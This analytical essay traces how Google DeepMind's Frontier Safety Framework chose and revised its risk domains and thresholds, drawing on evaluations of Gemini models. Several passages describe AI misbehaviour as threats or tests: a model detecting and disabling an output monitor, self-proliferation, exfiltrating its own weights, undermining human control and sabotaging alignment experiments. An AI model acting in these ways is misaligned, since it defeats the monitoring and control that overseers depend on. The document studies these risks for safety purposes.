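None of the four experiments resembles the large-scale harm that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. People care little about the history of tomatoes, so changing their minds about it is weak evidence that a model could change their vote or recruit them into a violent group. A Google DeepMind researcher responding to criticism online was also sceptical about how much the persuasion tests could prove, but he considered them well worth publishing.

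#### Cybersecurity

The main cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret piece of text. The researchers gave the model a command line, so it could run programs and react to the results without human help.

Riviere and colleagues reported that Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 of 76 challenges from a public set called InterCode-CTF, 3 of 13 from Google DeepMind's own set, and none of the 13 based on Hack the Box, a training platform for hackers. The researchers left out public challenges that required internet access, so the InterCode-CTF score is not comparable with results published by others. The *Gemini* report notes that the strongest models could solve entry-level challenges, but that all of them struggled to explore and plan over many steps.

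The models also answered multiple-choice questions about whether code was vulnerable or whether a change fixed a security problem. Ultra scored 54%, 59% and 74% on three question sets, and the first two scores were close to chance.

In the July talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) described the capture-the-flag challenges as toy examples designed mainly for entertainment and training. The suite lacked very difficult challenges near the level at which the company would have to act. A low score was therefore quite good evidence that Gemini 1.0 could not carry out a serious attack by itself.

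#### Self-proliferation

The self-proliferation tests measured whether a model could acquire resources and keep copies of itself running. Tasks included installing a Bitcoin wallet and setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. Phuong mentioned more ambitious tasks in the talk, such as building a product that people would pay for or editing a podcast so that a celebrity seems to ask for donations to the AI.

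Gemini 1.0 Ultra completed none of ten tasks from start to finish. The researchers also divided the tasks into 45 milestones and tested each separately. Ultra passed 16, including all the milestones of one task that it could not complete as a whole.

A model that scores zero out of ten may be close to success or far from it, so the researchers estimated how much help it would need from an expert, measured in bits of information. For example, the model can suggest several next steps and an expert can pick the best one. Picking one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits, so picking one of eight takes 3 bits. If none of the suggestions works, a person can do the task instead, and the researchers measure the probability *p* that the model would have produced the same steps. The help then amounts to −log₂ *p* bits, so a solution that the model had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing counts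 as 10 bits.

Ultra would have needed 13,026 bits to complete all ten tasks. The average of about 1,300 bits per task is as much information as an expert would provide by picking the best of eight options more than 400 times. The next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also completed none of the tasks but needed only 11,046 bits, so the measure showed progress that the pass rate did not. Phuong hoped that plotting the measure over time would help predict when models would succeed, but said there was very little research on such predictions.

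#### Self-reasoning

In the self-reasoning tests, a model could do its task only by identifying and changing something about its own situation. In an example from Phuong's talk, the task is to write an angry email containing a swear word, but a monitoring program blocks all swear words in the model's output. The model has to detect the monitor and switch it off.

The *Gemini* report, which calls this area "situational awareness", says the models generally could not notice such opportunities without hints. Phuong explained that the tests should show when models become aware of the safeguards around them, so that the company knows when it needs stricter ones. Google DeepMind returned to this problem in its 2025 tests of stealth and situational awareness.

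#### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge

Google also tested Gemini 1.0 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which are not among the four areas of the March 2024 paper. According to the *Gemini* report, experts rated the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions on each of the biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They judged, for instance, how accurate an answer was and whether a non-expert could act on it. For chemical risks, the company used more than 360 questions with fixed answers. It concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

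### The forecasts

In late 2023, Google DeepMind asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, when frontier models would reach certain critical capability levels. Phuong said the forecasters generally expected this to happen soon, in 2025 or 2027 for some levels, but did not specify which ones. Dragan and colleagues mention that the March 2024 paper includes predictions by expert forecasters.

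In version 1.0, Google DeepMind planned to implement the framework by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialised. If the forecasters were right about 2025, the company would have had only months to spare for some of the levels, or no time at all.

Google DeepMind does not use the forecasts to choose domains in version 1.0, and lists forecasting the arrival of CCLs as future work. The forecasts might have helped with that choice, since it makes sense to prepare first for the capabilities that will arrive first, but only in part, because they concern when a capability arrives and not how much harm follows.

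### From tested capabilities to domains

The table compares the nine capabilities from 2023 with the tests on Gemini 1.0 and the domains of version 1.0.

| Capability in the 2023 list | Tested on Gemini 1.0? | Domain in version 1.0 | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Yes | Cyber | Strong |
| Self-proliferation | Yes | Autonomy | Strong for acquiring resources and running copies; escape is missing |
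| AI development | Partly, within self-proliferation | Machine learning research | Strong in concept, weak in testing |
| Weapons acquisition | Only through CBRN questions, outside the four areas | Biosecurity | Partial, since the domain covers only biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Only as part of other tasks | Part of the definition of autonomy | Partial |
| Situational awareness | Yes, as self-reasoning | None; misalignment named as future work | None yet |
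| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | None | None |
| Deception | Yes, together with persuasion | None | None |
| Political strategy | No | None | None |

Cybersecurity has the clearest link, as it appears in the 2023 list, the 2024 tests and the framework. The tests better fit the cyber CCL on automated attacks against poorly protected organisations, because a model that breaks into servers by itself shows some of the skill those attacks would need. The other cyber CCL concerns an amateur who uses a model to carry out a sophisticated attack, and researchers would have to observe people working with the model to measure that.

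The autonomy CCL closely resembles the earlier idea of self-proliferation. But Shevlane and colleagues' description of self-proliferation also included a model breaking out of a controlled environment and copying out its own weights, which a misaligned model might do against its developer's wishes. Google DeepMind left both out of version 1.0, which defined autonomy as a misuse risk.

The company's reason for including autonomy is also less clear than the strong link suggests. Its stated criterion was likelihood, but two months after version 1.0 was released, Phuong called self-proliferation "perhaps one of the less likely threat models". Google DeepMind may have included autonomy partly because tests for it already existed, although it has not said so.

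Earlier work had touched on machine learning research, although it was not one of the four tested areas. The 2023 paper warned that a model could make people who build potentially dangerous AI more productive. Google DeepMind raised a similar concern in version 1.0, that such a model could help malicious actors develop advanced AI. The self-proliferation tests also covered some relevant skills. The *Gemini* report describes them as including tasks related to self-improvement, and by July 2024, Phuong's team was testing whether models could do simple training runs or reproduce a research paper from scratch. The 2023 list does not include the framework's concern that AI progress could speed up out of control.

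The framework's biosecurity domain narrowed the earlier category of weapons acquisition to biological weapons. But its separate CCLs for amateurs and experts preserve a distinction that Shevlane and colleagues made in 2023 between instructions for building a weapon and scientific discoveries that make new weapons possible. Google's test questions for Gemini 1.0 are closer to the amateur CCL, since they mostly measured whether the model could pass on dangerous knowledge.

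*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a Google DeepMind blog post about the 2023 paper, groups dangerous capabilities into those that could threaten security, exert influence, or evade oversight. Version 1.0 of the framework covers much of the security group. It has no domain for influence, although persuasion, deception and political strategy make up a third of the paper's list, and it covers evading oversight only as future work on misalignment. Later versions fill much of both gaps.

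### Possible reasons for leaving out persuasion

Google DeepMind did not explain in version 1.0 or its announcement why it left out persuasion. The weak persuasion results for Gemini 1.0 do not account for the omission. The models lied less convincingly than people and had no clear effect on donations, but they did even worse at self-proliferation, where they failed every task, and the company still included autonomy. CCLs also concern future models, so weak results in early 2024 were not a reason to leave out a domain.

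Phuong, a member of the safety team, said that the company considered the seven threat models in version 1.0 "particularly likely and particularly tractable to address". The framework mentions only likelihood. If tractability also mattered, the company could have left out a risk it considered serious because it did not yet know how to measure or reduce it.

This would fit persuasion quite well, because persuading voters or customers is usually legal, which makes it hard to say where a dangerous level of persuasion begins. Phuong also presented the evidence for risks from persuasion as weaker than the evidence for biological weapons and cyberattacks. For biological weapons, Phuong's talk cited an OpenAI study in which people with access to a language model planned a slightly better attack than people without one. For cyberattacks, it cited research in which AI agents hacked websites autonomously.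 Phuong introduced the risks of extremist recruitment and election interference with the words "perhaps more speculatively".

A more direct explanation is available only second-hand, in a listener's summary of another talk that Phuong gave in 2024. According to the summary, the team was also working on persuasion and misalignment but had not got far enough to include them in the framework's first version. If that is accurate, the two domains were left out mostly because the work was not ready.

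In an online discussion of version 1.0, a Google DeepMind researcher said the team had started with deliberate misuse because it expected misuse to appear before harm from misaligned AI. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan likewise wrote in October 2024 that the work so far had focused mainly on misuse. This focus explains why version 1.0 had no domain for situational awareness, which matters most when a model is misaligned. It does not explain why persuasion was also left out, because a propagandist can misuse a persuasive model.

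### What "builds on our research" can mean

Dragan and colleagues said that the framework builds on research on *evaluating* critical capabilities. Read literally, this is a claim about methods, and the two papers support it. The 2023 paper proposed testing models regularly during development and using the results to decide on training, deployment and security. Google DeepMind adopted all of this in some form, and version 1.0 links to Shevlane's blog post where it introduces early warning evaluations. The 2024 paper provided tests and a way to estimate how far a model is from passing them.

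Besides the research, Dragan and colleagues named "responsible capability scaling" as a source for these methods. This is the general approach of setting capability thresholds and planning mitigations in advance, which METR, Anthropic and OpenAI had described in 2023.

The papers offer less support for the choice of domains. They explain why cyber-offence and self-proliferation could be dangerous, show that researchers can test for them, and also name AI development and weapons as concerns. But a test of Gemini 1.0 measures only what that model could do at the time. It cannot show that future models are more likely to cause severe harm through biology than through manipulation. Google DeepMind has not published the comparison of domains needed to support that conclusion.

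Two months after the release of version 1.0, Phuong called the link between the tests and the thresholds "very rough" and said that the tests were still too easy to show when the company should take drastic action. Google DeepMind could therefore use the suite to establish that Gemini 1.0 was far from most of the dangers it had listed, but not to decide exactly where to set the CCLs.

In version 1.0, the company attributes its choice of domains to "preliminary analyses" of autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. These analyses may have drawn on the two papers, but their purpose was different, namely to find the paths by which a model could cause harm.

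## Why weapons and cyberattacks are covered

Google DeepMind has covered biological weapons and cyberattacks since version 1.0 of the framework. Its reasons for both start from the observation that most people who might want to carry out a severe attack lack the knowledge, skill or money to do so. A capable model could supply some of what they lack. The company's account of who these people are and what stops them changed considerably between versions.

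| Threshold | Actor | Obstacle | What a model would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio amateur enablement (1.0) | Non-expert | Does not know how to obtain or misuse harmful agents | Explains known threats |
| Bio expert enablement (1.0) | Person with a PhD or more | Very few agents can do exceptional harm | Helps develop new ones |
| CBRN uplift (2.0) | Low-resourced actor | Not stated | Helps with scientific procedures |
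| CBRN uplift (3.0 and 3.1) | Low to medium resourced actor | Depends on the scenario | Adds severe expected harm |
| Cyber autonomy (1.0 and 2.0) | Person with limited expertise | Cost of each attack | Makes attacks cheap enough to repeat on a large scale |
| Cyber enablement (1.0) | Amateur | Expertise and effort at every stage | Helps with the difficult steps |
| Cyber uplift (2.0) | Fairly well-resourced actor | Cost of a severe attack | Cuts the cost at least tenfold |
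| Cyber uplift (3.0 and 3.1) | Not named | Cost of a severe attack | Adds severe expected harm |

### Amateurs and experts

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind reasoned that many biological threats are out of reach for non-experts because they don't know which agents could do harm or how to acquire and misuse them. A language model could fill these gaps with what specialists already know, by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions. The company thought this could make society significantly more vulnerable to fatal attacks.

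Experts already have much of this knowledge, but they are limited because only a very small number of biological agents could cause harm of exceptional magnitude. A model that helped an expert find another such agent, or enhance an existing one, would make a very severe event more likely. Google DeepMind mentioned accidents as well as attacks here, so the expert might be a legitimate researcher who makes a mistake. None of the later CBRN thresholds mentions accidents.

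The amateur threshold was therefore mainly about how many people could carry out an attack, and the expert threshold about how much damage one attack could do. They also call for different tests, because an amateur needs complete instructions that a beginner can follow, while an expert needs help with original research. Safeguards are probably easier to design against amateurs, whose questions would look odd coming from a working biologist, than against experts, whose questions might look like ordinary science.

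People disagree about whether a lack of knowledge is what stops amateurs. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a procedure and can't easily learn from a text. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind acknowledged that this makes it hard to infer real-world risk from tests of a model's answers. It considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory tasks related to a biological threat. Some had help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had only the internet. If practical skill is the main obstacle, the two groups should perform about equally well.

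External testers of Gemini 3 Pro found that it could save time for technically trained users but helped less trained users minimally and sometimes hindered them. This fits the view that amateurs need more than information. However, the finding covers only one model, and a later one might explain procedures well enough to make up for some of the experience amateurs lack.

Even if tests showed that a model clearly helped novices, they would not show how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how many people would attempt one. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes much disagreement among experts about how seriously to take such threats, especially from people acting alone. The report proposes a simple way to estimate risk from test results, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

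### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Google DeepMind did not say why version 1.0 listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks only as candidates for inclusion, although it already tested its models for them. The reason may be that setting a CCL takes more analysis than testing a model does. Experts can judge whether a model's answers about radioactive material are accurate without deciding which answers would be dangerous enough to require action. To set a CCL, the company also has to identify a path to severe harm and the minimal capabilities it requires. In 2024, it reported a preliminary analysis for only one weapons domain, biosecurity.

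Biology is also a sensible place to start, for reasons the company has not spelled out. A contagious pathogen can spread far beyond the site of an attack because it reproduces, which chemicals and radioactive materials can't do. Nuclear weapons can kill on a huge scale, but they require rare and closely guarded materials that a chatbot can't provide. Information alone may therefore bring an attacker closer to a catastrophe in biology than in the other fields. In tests of Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, the model's nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but added little to what was already on the web.

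In version 2.0, Google DeepMind replaced the two biological thresholds with a single CBRN threshold. It gave no reason for adding chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rationale given with the new threshold was about how well to protect the model's weights, and the only example of a mass casualty event was an attack with a self-replicating agent. That example fits biological weapons, so the public threat model for the wider domain was still largely biological.

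Google DeepMind tests the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields separately. For Gemini 3 Pro, experts tried to get the model's help with scenarios in each field, and outside testers assessed chemical and biological risks in one exercise and radiological and nuclear risks in another. A single threshold can work if the company judges each field on its own evidence. The company describes its decision as an expert judgement about particular scenarios rather than an average across fields, which could hide a dangerous result in one of them.

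### From expertise to resources

Under version 2.0, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it could significantly help a "low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols, which are procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. The help had to substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

The framework distinguished attackers by expertise in version 1.0 and by resources in version 2.0. The two do not always go together, as with a biologist who has a doctorate but works alone with few resources. A rich extremist group without any scientists would have counted as an amateur in version 1.0, but it does not fit version 2.0's description of an attacker with few resources.

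The new threshold was narrower in another way. The expert threshold in version 1.0 applied to anyone with enough training who might develop a new biological threat, including a scientist in a well-equipped laboratory, but version 2.0 had no threshold for such a scientist.

Google DeepMind came closest to an explanation later, in version 3.1, where it wrote that actors with low to medium resources would probably experience the most CBRN uplift. This is plausible, since a government weapons programme can hire specialists and would gain less from a model than a small group would. But a small improvement for an organisation already close to a devastating weapon could add more harm than a large improvement for someone who would still fail. The company's choice is easier to defend if such organisations are few and have strong reasons not to attack.

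The choice of actor also matters for the company's argument that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to steal its weights. Those people could get the weights without stealing them if a more skilled group stole and published them. The company may therefore need to protect the weights from people with no interest in biological weapons.

### Reference scenarios

In version 3.0, the company extended the threshold to "low to medium resourced actors" and tied it to "reference scenarios". The first change brought back some of the attackers that version 2.0 had left out, such as a moderately funded group with its own equipment. The company does not define low or medium resources in the framework, so outsiders can't tell how large a budget or team the threshold covers. The company also did not restore the separate threshold for experts who develop new biological agents.

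Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes how experts use reference scenarios, which are specific accounts of how an attack might happen. They divide a scenario into stages and summarise what someone could learn about each stage from the internet alone. Then they try to get answers from the model that would help a specified kind of attacker get further. The company also asks the model open-ended questions that cover attackers with different profiles, resources, equipment and aims. Its experts consider all the results together when they decide whether the model could add expected harm on a severe scale.

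Under version 2.0, a model might have reached the threshold by giving good advice on a dangerous laboratory procedure. Version 3.0 requires the advice to make a difference to a whole scenario. Suppose an attack requires five stages and an attacker can't manage the second or the fourth. A model that solves only the second adds little expected harm, because the attacker is still stuck at the fourth, while one that gives mediocre help with both may add much more.

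This is an improvement if the scenarios are realistic and cover the main dangers. The company says it will keep evaluating additional ones. It has a good reason not to publish its scenarios in detail, since a realistic description of how to cause mass casualties could help an attacker, but this also prevents the public from checking the selection.

Outside testers can reduce this problem somewhat. Google DeepMind says its external testers chose their own methods, and those assessing chemical and biological risks built their exercise around scenarios. Their results agreed with the company's. This is useful evidence about the model, but weaker evidence that the company's scenarios are complete, because similar experts may overlook the same possibilities.

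### The lower CBRN threshold

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. It explained that TCLs are meant to capture significant risks that may appear at lower capability levels than the CCLs. For example, a model might be able to help with a poisoning that kills a few people before it could help start an epidemic.

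The company gives this reason for TCLs in general and does not say why CBRN received one when cyber and harmful manipulation did not. Smaller CBRN attacks may have seemed more urgent than smaller cyberattacks. In its rationales for security, the company considers defences against some CBRN threats difficult to build, but expects automated defence and social adaptation to reduce the harm from cyberattacks.

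Another possible reason is that version 3.0 changed the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold under that version, but the company kept safeguards as a precaution. A TCL turns this kind of precaution into a rule for models that could help with a smaller attack. A TCL may also be more relevant to chemical and radiological weapons, whose effects can't spread from person to person like a contagious disease.

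A model that reaches the CBRN TCL needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, and the company has to judge that risk acceptable before it releases the model outside Google. The requirements are lighter than for a CCL, since the company does not have to write a safety case and recommends no particular security level. It uses early warning evaluations to check how close a model is to the TCL, but sets alert thresholds only for CCLs.

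Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains separate CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN but only a CCL assessment for cybersecurity, following the thresholds in version 3.1. So six months after the company said it might add TCLs for other risks, it was not yet assessing a model against a cybersecurity TCL.

### Cheaper attacks and more capable attackers

The company initially gave two arguments for covering cyberattacks, in version 1.0. One was about effort. People with limited expertise can already attack poorly protected organisations, so a model would not give them a new ability. But each attack takes time and effort, which limits the damage.

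Automation could change this in two ways. Suppose an attack takes a criminal ten hours and brings in $300 on average. If the criminal values their time at $50 an hour, the attack costs $500 and is not worth doing, but it becomes profitable if a model can do it for $5. The criminal can also attack far more organisations, because their working hours no longer limit the number of attacks. Many more organisations become victims, even though the attacks are no more sophisticated.

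The other argument was about skill. Severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure, require expertise and effort at many stages, and an amateur who fails at one essential stage can't complete the attack. Google DeepMind expected that models could help amateurs through the difficult stages as they got better at writing, programming, using tools and understanding attack strategies. It made a very similar argument about amateurs and biological weapons.

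In version 2.0, Google DeepMind kept a threshold for each of the two arguments but changed both thresholds. The one for attacks on poorly protected organisations had required full automation, but a model could now also reach it by drastically reducing the cost of these attacks. This better matches the reason for the threshold, because an attack that needs five minutes of human work can spread almost as widely as one that needs none.

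The other threshold changed more. In version 1.0, it addressed the risk that amateurs would gain the skill to carry out severe attacks. In version 2.0, it concerned cost, as the first threshold already did. The worry was now that "fairly well-resourced" groups already able to carry out such attacks could strike critical businesses, government bodies or infrastructure at lower cost and therefore more often.

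The company did not explain the change. The change may have made the threat easier to study, since investigators can examine the cost of past severe attacks, while there are few known cases of amateurs disrupting national infrastructure. But a fall in average cost may not capture the effect on people with very little skill, because a cost comparison leaves out amateurs who couldn't have carried out the attack at any price.

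### The tenfold cost reduction

Version 2.0 stated how much help with high-impact attacks was too much. A model reached the threshold if it significantly assisted with such attacks and reduced their overall cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more", which means at least tenfold. The comparison was with the AI technology and tools of 2024. If *C*₂₀₂₄ is the cost of an attack with those tools and *C*ₘ is the cost with the new model, the condition is:

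*C*₂₀₂₄ / *C*ₘ ≥ 10

Whether a model reaches a tenfold threshold for cost reduction can depend on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, an attack would cost $1.2 million without generative AI and $1 million with the AI tools of 2024, and a new model reduces the cost to $110,000. The cost falls by a factor of about 10.9 compared with no generative AI, which meets the threshold, but by about 9.1 compared with the 2024 tools, which falls just short.

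Comparing every model with the same year lets the company notice when the help models give attackers increases gradually. If each new generation of models halves the cost of an attack, no model saves more than a factor of two over its predecessor, but the first four generations save factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16 compared with 2024, so the fourth passes the threshold. A fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time, however, because experts have to imagine how attackers would work today with tools that nobody uses any more.

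The company did not explain why it chose a factor of ten, but giving a figure at least made its position possible to discuss. A critic could argue that a threefold saving would already lead to many more attacks, or that well-funded attackers would hardly notice a tenfold one. Version 3.0 replaced the figure with additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

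### Costing an attack by phase

To estimate savings, Google DeepMind examined more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years. They included ransomware, data theft, espionage by states, attacks on critical infrastructure and self-spreading programs called worms. According to its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company went through each attack with one or two specialists. It divided the attack into seven phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's final goal, and asked the specialists what each phase would cost. It then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

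These estimates can be combined with a simple formula, although the company has not said exactly how it does so. If phase *i* costs *cᵢ* and AI can automate a share *aᵢ* of it at negligible cost, then:

cost reduction = Σ*cᵢ* / Σ*cᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*)

The numbers in this table are invented, and the phases follow the company's list.

| Phase | Cost without AI | Share automated | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|
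| Reconnaissance | $200,000 | 90% | $20,000 |
| Weaponization | $300,000 | 95% | $15,000 |
| Delivery | $50,000 | 80% | $10,000 |
| Exploitation | $150,000 | 90% | $15,000 |
| Installation | $50,000 | 80% | $10,000 |
| Command and control | $100,000 | 70% | $30,000 |
| Actions on objectives | $150,000 | 40% | $90,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | 81% | $190,000 |

AI automates at least 80 percent of the work in five of the seven phases here, but the total cost falls only by a factor of about 5.3. The last phase accounts for almost half of what remains. If AI could not help with that phase at all, the attack would still cost at least $150,000, so improving the other six phases could reduce the total by at most a factor of 6.7. A model therefore cannot reach a tenfold reduction without helping with the bottlenecks, the phases that keep an attack expensive or difficult.

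The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) applies this idea to testing. Rodriguez and colleagues considered existing tests too haphazard because researchers measured hacking skills without working out where those skills matter in an attack. The team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They derived seven typical attack chains from these attempts and looked for the phases in each where AI could reduce attackers' costs the most.

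Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also found that existing tests neglected parts of an attack where AI could be especially useful, such as staying hidden and keeping access to a system. A model's success at finding software flaws in tests would reveal little about these abilities.

Google DeepMind built on this work with later "key skills" tests, which cover reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack). With an outside partner, the company first made 50 challenges testing individual bottlenecks. It later added harder challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish and cover all seven chains. The harder challenges address a weakness of the first set, since a model might manage each step alone but lose track of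 its plan when it has to connect them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, similarly suggests that developers map out misuse scenarios, identify the steps that most hinder attackers, and focus on preventing models from helping with those steps.

The method is limited by having only one or two specialists per case, since their estimates are bound to vary. It is also limited by its cases, which are past attacks carried out mostly without much help from AI. An attacker with a capable model might skip an expensive phase or choose a different kind of attack, and a breakdown of old attacks would miss this. The 12,000 incidents partly address this because they involve real uses of AI, but they show what attackers tried with earlier models.

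The cyber domain has a firmer empirical basis than CBRN because Google DeepMind can study many severe cyberattacks and safely let a model attempt a complete attack on a simulated network. It can't do the equivalent with a biological weapon.

### One threshold for cyber

In version 3.0, the company replaced its two cyber thresholds with the current CCL, which names neither an attacker nor a required cost reduction.

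Merging the two thresholds has some logic. After version 2.0, both were about reducing the resources needed for attacks, and they differed mostly in how well the target was protected. The distinction between a model that acts alone and one that helps a person had also become less useful. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes full or partial automation of key skills as the way AI reduces the resources needed for sophisticated attacks, so automation is one form of uplift and does not need its own threshold.

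But after the merger, it is unclear where the argument about scale fits. The threshold for attacks on poorly protected organisations is gone, and the remaining one applies to "high impact" attacks. Version 2.0 used similar words for attacks on organisations with strong security or on critical national infrastructure. If the company still uses them that way, a model that let criminals attack a hundred thousand small businesses might not meet the threshold, even though this risk was one of the company's original reasons for covering cyber.

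Cost still matters in practice. The company says its cyber threat modelling focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks, and that its tests are meant to help estimate the average reduction. It no longer publishes the reduction at which it would consider the CCL reached, which was the only number outsiders could have compared with test results. However, the new definition is closer to what the company wants to prevent.

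### Improvements in defence

Since version 2.0, Google DeepMind has argued that AI may strengthen defenders as well as attackers. In version 3.1, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It still doesn't think very costly security is warranted, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm after a theft. This argument concerns how strongly to protect the model's weights, and the company has not used it to question whether the framework should cover cyberattacks.

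There is good evidence that defenders benefit from AI that can find software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* notes that an AI agent able to find unknown flaws in critical software is useful to responsible defenders but dangerous in attackers' hands. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first released the model to a selected group of cyber defenders. According to Google, the model found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Finding such a flaw before criminals do gives the software's maker a chance to fix it.

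Attackers are also benefiting from AI. Google says its Threat Intelligence Group identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that has no fix yet, and believes AI helped develop it. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack. This one case doesn't show how many similar exploits have gone unnoticed.

Early access gives defenders a head start only while the developer controls who can use the model. Finding a flaw is also easier than removing it everywhere, because every organisation that uses the software has to install the update. A large bank may do this within days, while a small hospital may take months. The poorly protected organisations in the company's original argument about cost are therefore among the least likely to benefit from better defences.

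The argument also fits awkwardly with the current definition of the CCL. A model reaches the CCL only if it adds severe expected harm, and a sensible estimate of that harm already takes defences into account. If better defences cancelled out the help to attackers, the model would not reach the CCL. The company would therefore count the same defences twice if it also used them to justify weaker security for a model that had reached it. It can avoid this if it means extra measures that people would take only after a theft, such as urgent updates. But then the argument depends on somebody noticing the theft quickly, and the framework contains no estimate of how long that would take.

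## Why AI systems that speed up AI research are covered

Google DeepMind covers models that speed up AI research because they could make other dangers arrive sooner or spread to more people. Unlike instructions for a chemical weapon, a better way of training models is not dangerous in itself, and AI laboratories look for one every day. In version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind called this capability a "cross-cutting risk factor" that may reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general.

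Whether faster AI research is dangerous depends on what else speeds up. If AI research, defences and safety research all advanced twice as fast, people would face the same problems with the same preparation, only earlier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats as open questions whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether human oversight can keep pace. AI can't easily speed up some preparations, such as passing a law or building a vaccine factory.

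### Proliferation and hyperbolic growth

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind treated this domain as a misuse risk because it was mostly concerned that, if a lab mismanaged a model that was good at AI research, malicious actors could use it to develop advanced systems of their own.

It qualified this argument by saying that misuse would become more harmful if AI models at that point had capabilities like those in the other CCLs. Helping a criminal group build a better model matters much more if such models can plan cyberattacks than if they can only write essays. Much of the danger at the lower threshold therefore came from the other domains.

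The threshold for full automation did not need this condition. The company expected that anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly exceed the other CCLs. It also warned of "hyperbolic growth" in AI capabilities.

If *A* is the level of AI capability and *k* is a constant, the two kinds of growth are:

- Exponential: d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, so each doubling takes the same time.
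- Hyperbolic: d*A*/d*t* = *kA*², so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. With hyperbolic growth, the next two take 6 and 3 months, so capability is 8 times as high after 21 months. With exponential growth, every doubling takes 12 months, and capability is only about 3.4 times as high by then. AI could follow the hyperbolic pattern for a while if each better model sped up the search for further improvements. It couldn't do so for long, because capability would have to become infinite after 24 months. Chip shortages, slow experiments or increasingly difficult research problems would limit growth at some point.

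Nobody knows how early that point would come. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some recent evidence. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) This makes Google DeepMind's concern less speculative than it was in 2024, although a bottleneck could still appear as research speeds up further.

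### Society's ability to adapt

Google DeepMind kept the domain among the misuse risks in version 2.0 but added the concern that AI progress could accelerate to "potentially destabilizing levels". It argued that the theft of a model that greatly speeds up AI research could affect society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, perhaps for a long time.

Adapting to new models is slow because people have to notice what the models can do, agree on rules, and train staff to enforce them. If a new generation arrives every six months instead of every two years, regulators may still be writing rules for models that nobody uses any more.

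The company made this argument about theft, but it applies equally to a lab that keeps its model secure and uses it to speed up its own research. Protecting the weights does not slow that research.

The argument does, however, support strong security against theft. Version 1.0 described several security levels without assigning them to thresholds. In version 2.0, the company recommended level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for full automation, compared with level 2 for CBRN and cyber. Thieves could use a stolen model that is good at AI research to build models for any purpose, whereas one that is good at hacking would mostly help them hack. The company thought full automation could be catastrophic if hostile actors had rapidly improving systems that nobody could defend against. It considered level 4 worthwhile even though that level of security might slow innovation substantially.

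When Google DeepMind announced version 2.0, it called security a collective-action problem. If three labs have similar models and only one protects its model well, a thief can steal from the other two. The company therefore wrote that the whole field must adopt security level 4, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on what others did. It removed the warning about its own adoption in version 3.0, but it can still accept a lower security level if it judges that level adequate, for example because comparable models are no better protected.

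### Control, pressure to deploy and misuse

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind moved the domain out of the misuse category and named three ways models that accelerate AI progress could lead to harm. The models might be better able to undermine human control, they might give people a reason to deploy AI more widely, and outsiders might misuse them to obtain other powerful models. Only the risk of misuse by outsiders was carried over from version 1.0.

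On control, Flynn and colleagues pointed to such a model's potential for "undirected action" and the likelihood that labs will build it into AI development itself. There it might write the code that trains its successor, so its mistakes could have wider effects than a chatbot's bad advice to one customer. A shorter essay also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives sabotage of alignment experiments as one way people could lose oversight. These experiments test whether a model acts as its developers intend, so sabotaging one could lead developers to trust a dangerous model.

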